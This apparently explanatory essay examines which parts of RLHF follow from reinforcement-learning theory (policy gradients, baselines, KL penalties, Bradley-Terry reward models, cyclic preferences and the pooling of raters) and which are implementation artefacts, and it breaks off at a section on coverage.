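# Which parts of RLHF follow from reinforcement-learning theory and which are implementation artefacts

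## How RLHF works and what reinforcement-learning theory says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model pre-trained on web text learns to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question. People can't easily write a formula for what they want from an answer, and writing thousands of ideal answers by hand is slow and expensive. Choosing the better of two answers is much easier. RLHF converts these choices into a numerical score, then uses reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning concerned with acting to collect reward) to make high-scoring answers more probable.

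### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that most people have in mind, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers by the same next-token prediction as in pre-training.

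The second stage produces a reward model, a network that assigns a single score to a response to a given prompt. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then fitted the network to score preferred responses higher, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores.

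The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The fine-tuned language model now plays the part of the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. Another 31,000 prompts, this time with no human labels, go through a loop: the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, the code subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights, with clipping to keep each update small. The quantity to maximise is

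$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* a response, *r* the reward model's score and β a coefficient that somebody has to choose. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts probability where the reference model puts little.

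The penalty exists because *r* is only a fitted stand-in for human judgement. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that without the penalty a policy can drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. They also distinguish the formula above, which defines the target, from PPO, which is often confused with it but is one practical way of approximately reaching it. PPO trains a critic, a second network that predicts the expected return from each partial response, so a run can need four models in memory at once (policy, reference model, reward model and critic). Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, give this memory use as one reason to look for a simpler method.

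Most of these pieces were several years old by 2022. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's choices between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They gathered these choices while the agent was still learning. They noted that any reinforcement-learning algorithm suited to the domain would work, and used A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a language model, training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a given style and to summarise articles. This was the first of these papers to use the KL penalty and PPO. The PPO came from existing code, with a discount factor of 1, four passes over each batch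 and, in the paper's words, "default values for the other parameters". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a supervised model, collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, and gave the critic a separate network. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same method to general instructions, and their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of InstructGPT's settings therefore came from experiments on a model less than a two-hundredth the size of its largest version.

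Leading laboratories now use more than these three stages to train models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes recipes with many rounds of training, long reinforcement-learning runs on problems whose answers a program can check, and a final step that merges several specialist models into one. Many of the reasoning recipes omit the KL penalty. These recipes still use the policy gradient, which is the calculation at the centre of the third stage and the part with the clearest theory behind it.

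### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The theory describes an agent that, at each step *t*, finds itself in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters, which for a language model are the network's weights. A whole run from start to finish is a trajectory, τ. The return from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from there on,

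$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots,$$

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A small γ makes distant rewards count for little; at γ = 1 they count in full.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state *s* if the policy picks every action. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the first action is *a* and the policy picks the rest. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is how much better *a* does than the policy's average from the same state. Suppose the completions of a half-written answer score 2 on average, and those that continue with the word "however" average 3. Then "however" has an advantage of 1 in that state.

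There are two ways to fit a language model into this scheme. In the first, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state adds that token to the text. Stiennon and colleagues use this setup, with γ = 1 and a score from the reward model only when the summary is complete. In the second, the whole response is one action, after which the episode ends. Such a one-step problem is usually called a bandit, and Ouyang and colleagues use that term for their environment, though they apply the KL penalty at each token.

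Either way, RLHF is an unusual reinforcement-learning problem. A textbook agent starts with random behaviour in an environment whose dynamics it has to learn, and it often receives rewards along the way. In RLHF, the policy starts out competent, the transitions are known exactly because each action appends a token to the text, and the only score comes at the end. PPO and related algorithms come from the textbook setting, and this mismatch is the main reason to suspect that some of what RLHF inherited from them is unnecessary for language models.

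### Deriving the policy gradient

The aim is to find the change in θ that raises the expected return. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory under the current policy and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. Then

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),\qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau).$$

Nobody can compute that second sum. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are already about 2.5 billion responses of length two. Nor can one estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$ is not a probability and the sum is therefore not an average of anything. The log-derivative step repairs this. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta=\nabla_\theta p_\theta/p_\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, and substitution gives

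$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

Now it is an average over trajectories from the current policy, and a sample will do. One more simplification remains. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probabilities for each action, and the environment's probabilities for each transition. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. The rest have zero gradient:

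$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the expectation with an average over a few samples. In a language model, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response, so the formula equals $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. So far, it makes no difference whether the actions are tokens or whole responses.

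The policy-gradient derivation doesn't require the reward to be differentiable or to measure anything worthwhile. The formula gives the direction that increases the expected value of whatever score the programmer supplies, so no theorem about policy gradients can show that RLHF produces answers people like. The derivation does require that the samples come from the current policy and that $R$ not depend on θ. The second condition fails when the code folds the KL penalty into the reward, because the penalty contains the policy's own log-probability. The formula still holds because the expected gradient of that log-probability is zero, which is the same identity that justifies baselines.

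A baseline is a quantity *b* that one subtracts from the reward before multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability. Two lines show that it leaves the expected gradient alone, provided *b* depends at most on the state and the action comes from the policy itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

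$$=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities sum to one, so they cannot all increase at once. If *b* depended on the sampled action, it could not be moved outside the sum, and the proof would fail at its first step.

The identity also resolves the KL problem. Differentiating the penalised reward adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, which is zero by the identity with a constant in place of *b*. The code may therefore treat the penalised reward of a sampled response as a fixed number.

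*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity again to discard rewards that came before an action. Given the history up to step *t*, those earlier rewards are constants, so they contribute nothing on average and $G_t$ can replace $R(\tau)$ as the weight on $a_t$. With the value function as the baseline, the weight becomes $G_t-V^\pi(s_t)$, whose average for a given state and action is the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the raw return measures how good the outcome was, while the adjusted return measures how good it was compared with what was expected from that state.

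### A test for each part of the recipe

The derivation above makes some parts of RLHF compulsory and is silent about many others. Four labels are enough to sort them, taking the KL-penalised objective *J* as given:

- A part is *required* if removing it changes the optimum or breaks a guarantee, meaning a proved statement such as "this estimate of the gradient is right on average". The KL penalty is required in this sense. Without it the best policy would produce nothing but top-scoring responses.
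- It is *conditional* if it is required only under a stated assumption. The usual loss for the reward model is the right one if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they may not.
- It is an *estimator choice* if it changes the noise or the cost of the computation and leaves the expected gradient as it was. The number of responses to sample for each prompt is an example.
- It is an *artefact* if no derivation from the objective supports it. Lambert gives a likely candidate: PPO code for language models often divides the loss by the number of tokens in the response, a factor that comes from common practice and from no formal derivation.

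The verdicts depend on the starting objective. This is a weakness of the test, because anyone can make a trick count as *required* by writing it into the objective. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this. Their reinforcement-learning stage made the model worse on several public benchmarks, so they added a term that rewards the model for predicting pre-training text. The term is part of their printed objective, so deleting it changes the optimum, but maximising the expected human-preference score does not require it. Holding the objective fixed at reward minus KL penalty at least makes such additions visible.

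The labels also describe where a part of RLHF comes from, not how useful it is, and an artefact can improve results. When Ouyang and colleagues did supervised fine-tuning, the loss on held-out data began to get worse after one pass over the demonstrations, which would normally be a reason to stop. They made sixteen passes because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. A well-motivated part can also have little effect. PPO uses clipping to stop the policy from moving too far on old samples, but when Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama and Pythia models, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average. Switching it off, together with the corresponding clipping for the critic, made no meaningful difference to learning. These were models from 2023 in a setting where the policy changed slowly, so the finding does not show that clipping is useless everywhere.

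### An easy case: subtracting the average reward

Nearly all policy-gradient code subtracts some average of the rewards before computing an update. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, with rewards of 11 and 10. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of A, and currently chooses A with probability 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and the true policy gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 × (11 − 10) = 0.09. A single sample gives the following estimates.

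| Baseline | Estimate if A comes up | Estimate if B comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.10 | −9.00 | 0.09 | 3.03 |
| 10.9 (the average reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 10.1 (the least noisy choice) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

All three are right on average, but without a baseline the noise is more than thirty times the size of the signal. One unlucky sample of B then moves the policy far in a direction that only many later samples would correct. Subtracting the average reward removes about nine tenths of the noise. This is an *estimator choice* because it changes how many samples are needed but not the optimum or the expected gradient.

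The last row of the table shows that the advantage function does not give the lowest possible variance, although Lambert repeats the common claim that it does. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) explains, citing earlier work, that the baseline that minimises variance is an average that weights each action's reward in proportion to the squared size of its gradient. Here the rare response B has a much larger gradient, so the best baseline is close to B's score. In practice, the ordinary average is easy to compute and gives most of the benefit.

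The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the response just sampled. A running mean of past rewards meets this condition, as does the mean reward of the *other* responses to the same prompt, which is the baseline in RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). The plain mean of a group of *K* responses does not quite meet it, because each response contributes to its own baseline. Lambert shows that the leave-one-out advantage is exactly *K*/(*K* − 1) times the difference between the reward and the plain mean. The plain mean therefore yields the correct gradient multiplied by (*K* − 1)/*K*, or three quarters of it when *K* is 4. This leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, and a larger learning rate makes up the difference in size.

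If the code adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward, however, the factor (*K* − 1)/*K* shrinks only the reward's share of the update. The effective β is then *K*/(*K* − 1) times the configured value, which moves the optimum, though only slightly for large groups.

In the four founding papers, Christiano, Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues each shifted the reward model's output so that some reference set had a mean score of zero. By the baseline identity, adding a constant to every response's score is equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline, so the shift cannot alter what the policy should learn. The first two papers also rescaled the scores. Unlike the shift, rescaling changes the weight of the reward relative to β wherever there is a KL penalty.

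Although a baseline changes only the noise in each gradient estimate, it can change which action the policy settles on over a whole training run. Chung and colleagues studied a bandit with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and a policy that initially favoured the worse two. They trained it by natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. They compared two baselines with the same variance, one 0.5 below the variance-minimising baseline and one 0.5 above it. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline found the best action, but some with the lower one settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. When the baseline is low, almost any action the policy tries looks better than expected and becomes more probable, so the policy can keep reinforcing whichever actions it happened to try early. The paper also proves that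 there is a three-action bandit in which training with the variance-minimising baseline can settle on a worse action, while training with a noisier baseline reaches the best action with probability 1.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient with the state value as the baseline converges to the best policy at a rate proportional to 1/*t*, even though the variance of its estimates is unbounded with or without the baseline. In this setting, the baseline makes updates less aggressive. Because a convergence guarantee depends on it, the baseline's label for natural policy gradient would have to be *conditional*.

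RLHF code computes the ordinary gradient. In the simplest two-action version of the problem, the variance stays bounded with this gradient, and Chung and colleagues prove a favourable convergence result for it. However, they saw the same early commitment when they simulated the ordinary gradient, which is a reason to expect the choice of baseline to affect how quickly a language model narrows the range of its answers.

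## The reward model: what comparisons can and cannot determine

Reinforcement-learning theory takes the reward as given, so a reward learned from people's choices has to be justified by statistics and by assumptions about how people choose.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Write $y_w$ for the response that a rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that some reward function *r* satisfies

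$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Maximum likelihood means choosing the *r* that makes the observed choices most probable. Here it gives the loss

$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it to pairwise comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out.

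The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a preference probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 7 and 6. Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the loss. More comparisons of this kind won't determine those constants. If the reward model gives a poem 7 and a bug fix 2, that doesn't mean the poem is the better answer.

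Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about raters that lead to the logistic function. They assume that each response has a fixed true utility, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Gaussian biases give a different model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. After suitable rescaling, the two models' win probabilities never differ by more than 0.01, so the choice hardly matters for close contests. It matters more for lopsided contests, since a response that wins 99.9% of the time is 6.9 units ahead on the logistic curve but only about 5.3 on the rescaled Gaussian one.

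Chatbot leaderboards use the same model with far more data per competitor. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 language models and over 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response often appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The fit is still possible because the network computes scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) recovers the true reward differences as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is smooth and the assumptions about raters hold.

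### Which changes to the reward leave the best policy alone

The constants that comparisons can't determine don't affect which policy is best. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to *x* raises the objective *J* by the average of $c(x)$ over prompts. This average is the same for every policy because the prompts don't depend on the policy.

One can also pay out rewards in the middle of a response without disturbing the best policy, if they follow a particular pattern. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build on their result. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is zero once the response is finished. Then replace the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* as follows:

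$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Summed over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel and only $-\Phi(x)$ remains. For a language model, potential-based shaping therefore adds a constant per prompt, spread over the tokens.

Shaping can still make learning easier. In the earlier example, completions of a half-written answer scored 2 on average, and those that continued with "however" averaged 3. If Φ is the expected final score and γ is 1, then "however" receives a reward of 3 − 2 = 1, exactly its advantage, as soon as the policy writes it. Credit for the word no longer comes only at the end of the answer, and the optimum is the same, so shaping is an *estimator choice*. But if the code leaves a non-zero potential on finished responses, shaping adds different totals to different responses, and the best policy can change.

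Multiplying the reward by a positive number *k* is harmless when there is no KL penalty, since it multiplies every policy's expected reward alike. With the penalty,

$$k\,r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=k\Big(r-\frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

so scaling the reward by *k* has the same effect as dividing β by *k*. Doubling every score at β = 0.1 gives the same best policy as keeping the scores and setting β to 0.05.

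### How much of the reward the choices reveal

Skalse and colleagues put these facts into a general framework. They ask which changes to the reward would leave each source of data unchanged, and which would leave the result of each use of the reward unchanged. A data source is good enough for a particular use if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

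Unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories provably determine the reward up to potential-based shaping and the rewards of transitions that never happen. If a rater may compare trajectories with different starting points, the potential must have the same value in every starting state. In RLHF, the rater compares two answers to the same prompt, so that value can vary from prompt to prompt.

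The comparisons do determine the scale of the reward, through the raters' inconsistency. If 73% of choices favour answer A over answer B, the gap is 1; if 88% do, it is 2. If every choice favours A, the comparisons don't determine the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap grows. Noisy choices are therefore more informative than perfectly consistent ones, which reveal only an order. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering the scale depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. They also show that when a policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus (a close relative of the KL-penalised objective), rescaling the reward can change the policy, while shaping it does not.

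Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly. Any increasing transformation of the reward picks the same best answer from several samples, so a simple classifier that predicts whether a response wins could replace the Bradley-Terry loss for that purpose. Such a transformation can, however, change which policy maximises *J*.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a counterexample that shows why. Raters always prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, as do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. An agent must then choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so the agent should refuse it in the first case and take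 it in the second. Without a KL penalty, a language model would never face this gamble, since it could always produce the best response. The penalty makes it spread probability over several responses, and then the spacing of the rewards matters as well as their order.

The assumed shape of the curve can also change which option has the higher expected reward. Wang, Liu and Jin take three outcomes with preference probabilities of 0.7 (best over middle), 0.8 (middle over worst) and 0.903 (best over worst). A logistic curve with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 fits these probabilities, and a curve made of straight lines fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 0.61 chance of the best outcome and a 0.39 chance of the worst is slightly worse than the middle outcome on the logistic curve and slightly better on the other. (The paper prints the two chances the other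 way round, which makes the middle outcome preferable on both curves.) The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore *conditional*, meaning that it is the right loss if people's choices follow the logistic curve.

### Centring and rescaling the scores

Centring the scores, as the four founding papers did, subtracts a constant baseline, so it is an *estimator choice*. It still leaves an arbitrary constant for each prompt, because the comparisons don't determine the prompt's zero point, and its value in a trained network is an accident of initialisation and training. These constants can add a lot of noise. Suppose the network scores every answer to one prompt near 7 and every answer to another near 2. Subtracting the overall average of 4.5 from both makes all the answers to the first prompt look good and all the answers to the second look bad. A baseline computed separately for each prompt, such as RLOO's,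 removes the constants exactly. The constants also make it meaningless to compare average rewards between different sets of prompts, but a rise in average reward on a fixed set is meaningful as a change in the model's score.

Rescaling the reward changes the optimum for a fixed β, but an engineer who rescales once can compensate by tuning β. If the divisor changes during training, as it does with reward whitening, the effective β changes with it.

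### From comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning

Wang, Liu and Jin also give a positive result, and it comes closest to a theoretical licence for RLHF. Suppose that the true reward belongs to a known family of functions, and that people's choices follow a known curve whose slope is at least α over the whole range of possible reward differences. Take any reinforcement-learning algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best even when the reward of every trajectory is wrong by up to some amount *g*(ε). The theorem is that this algorithm can learn from comparisons with no additional trajectories. The number of questions for human raters grows as

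$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\varepsilon)^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *d* measures how many mistakes it can take to pin down one reward function in the family.

The proof works by placing an interface between the raters and the algorithm:

- The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that are consistent with the raters' answers so far, and one fixed trajectory for reference.
- When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, the interface returns that difference and nobody has to answer a question.
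- If they disagree, raters compare the new trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the curve, then discards the functions that no longer fit.

The undetermined constant causes no trouble, because every reward is relative to the same reference.

This justifies learning a reward from comparisons, but it doesn't cover the usual three-stage procedure. The guarantee requires a small error on every trajectory the algorithm queries, and the interface achieves this by querying the raters whenever the reward is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues did something similar by collecting comparisons during training. The InstructGPT recipe instead fits the reward model beforehand and freezes it. When the policy then produces answers unlike any that people compared, the reward model still scores them, but nothing bounds its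 error, which can lead to over-optimisation. Wang, Liu and Jin add that without good existing data, collecting enough comparisons in advance means solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

The bound can also be very large. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.197 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10. Since the number of questions depends on 1/α², widening the reward range from 1 to 10 multiplies 1/α² by almost 19 million. Wang, Liu and Jin conjecture that a finer analysis would remove this exponential growth.

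### When preferences go round in a circle

Everything so far assumes that a reward function exists. Suppose people ask for a bread recipe and compare three answers, where A is brief, B is thorough and C is funny. A third of the people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent. The table gives the share of people who prefer the answer in the row to the answer in the column.

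| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a cycle. No reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, a reward that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no cycle.

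The Bradley-Terry fit to this table gives all three answers the same reward. With equal rewards, the best policy under the penalty is the reference model. If that model produces A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, RLHF will leave those probabilities unchanged, even though people would prefer C to the reference model's answer about 64% of the time.

For arbitrary preferences, Wang, Liu and Jin replace the highest-reward policy with the *von Neumann winner*:

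$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose two players each choose a policy and score by how often people prefer their answer over the other's. The von Neumann winner is an equilibrium strategy of this game, so no rival policy beats it more than half the time. In the recipe example, it produces each answer with probability one third. Against a rival that always writes A, it ties when it writes A, wins a third of the time when it writes B and wins two thirds of the time when it writes C, which averages to one half. A von Neumann winner always exists. Social-choice theorists call it a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats it as an alternative target for aligning language models.

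Known algorithms can again find it. Wang, Liu and Jin make two copies of the environment, give each player control of one, and use the preference between the two trajectories as the reward. When preferences depend only on the final state, each player can run a reinforcement-learning algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes. Language models meet this condition because the final state contains the whole response. But the guarantees for finite tables of states are useless for language models, because the required number of samples grows with the square of the number of states, and every possible text is a state.

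Ordinary self-play also has a practical flaw. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that with the standard update, the latest policy keeps circling the equilibrium, and only the average of all the policies along the way converges to it. Using that average would require storing and combining many language models. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model stops the circling, but the policy then settles at the equilibrium of the penalised game. They therefore solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat, which they prove leads to the equilibrium of the original game. Someone who wants the KL penalty for its own sake, as in *J*, would be content with the penalised equilibrium.

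Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable. In their simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle, and they prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. The theorem holds the number of labellers fixed and assumes that each labeller draws a ranking from a distribution in which response *i* comes above response *j* with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards $\log\lambda$, so a scalar reward describes the population perfectly. The cycles come from taking majority votes in a small panel, which makes the result a better argument against trusting the majorities of a few labellers than against scalar rewards.

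Preferences do form cycles in practice. Wang, Liu and Jin cite 1969 experiments by Amos Tversky in which people's preferences were intransitive. Language models that act as judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These are older models, and their rates don't carry over to human raters.

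The scalar output is *required* by *J* as written, because *J* contains one number per response. It is *conditional* as a summary of what people prefer, because it can represent their preferences only if those preferences contain no cycles.

### Whose preferences the reward stands for

Even when majority preferences form no cycle, pooling raters can give the highest reward to a response that most raters rank below another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank three responses A, B, C and three labellers rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. Yet the Bradley-Terry fit to all fifteen pairwise choices ranks A first, with a score about 0.31 above C's and 1.55 above B's, because A wins seven of its ten comparisons, while C wins six and B two. When each pair is compared equally often and the reward function is unrestricted, the fit ranks responses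 by total wins, as the Borda count voting rule does.

Choosing A isn't absurd, since nobody ranks it last, whereas two people in five rank C last. The problem is that nobody decided on this rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) confirms that such conflicts with the majority can occur even when every pair is compared equally often. However, the fit respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair, a result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes to Xiao and colleagues. Switching to DPO doesn't help, because its implicit reward pools raters in the same way, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

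Modelling the raters separately is difficult. If half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent and chose at random. Complete rankings would reveal the two groups, since B would always come in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a general result from Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. If the dataset records who made each choice, one can fit a reliability parameter for each rater or a personalised reward. Liu, Shi and Sun describe both, and note that someone still has to decide whether the target is an average, a subgroup or an individual.

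Even a single rater may not have a stable reward to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and found that the typical annotator, not just a careless few, treated similar prompts inconsistently.

Pooling raters' comparisons is therefore *conditional* on the raters sharing one reward and one level of noise. When they don't, *J* does not determine whose preferences *r* represents. The weighting by total wins then comes from the loss, which makes it an *artefact* under the four-way test.

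### Alternatives, and the case for keeping Bradley-Terry

Recent alternatives relax different assumptions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a response's quality, and derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a part that a scalar can represent and a cyclic part. It also describes the General Preference Model, which gives each response a short vector instead of a number and computes a preference score from each pair of vectors. Swapping the two responses reverses the score's sign. With two-dimensional vectors, three responses spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next.

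The vectors also save computation. A network that reads two responses together needs 28 runs to compare every pair among eight responses, while the General Preference Model, like a scalar reward model, needs eight.

Changing the preference model doesn't settle what to optimise. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, both the von Neumann winner and reward maximisation without a penalty always produce A. The von Neumann winner mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes a target that reflects each group's share of the population.

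The practical case for Bradley-Terry is that it takes little compute, works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, and does little harm when its assumptions are nearly true. Liu and colleagues prove that if preferences follow the model, reward maximisation and the game reach the same solution in the limit of zero KL penalty. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on curated comparisons, makes the practical case explicitly, acknowledging that human preferences are partly intransitive and using the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate". Its pipeline searches the data for cycles and near-ties, then corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with a trusted reward model. Combining human and model annotation in this way gave 93% agreement on objective preferences and 84% on subjective ones, against 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. Removing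 a cycle is sensible if it comes from careless labelling of a factual question, but in the recipe example it would mean overruling two thirds of the people on at least one pair of answers.

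## Preference data: which responses are compared, and when

The objective *J* contains a reward but doesn't specify which responses people should compare to learn it. With unlimited data, the fit converges to the same reward differences whichever pairs people see, provided that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent the true reward, and every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison. Under those conditions, the selection of pairs is an *estimator choice*. However, real datasets are small, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that they may not contain.

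### Coverage

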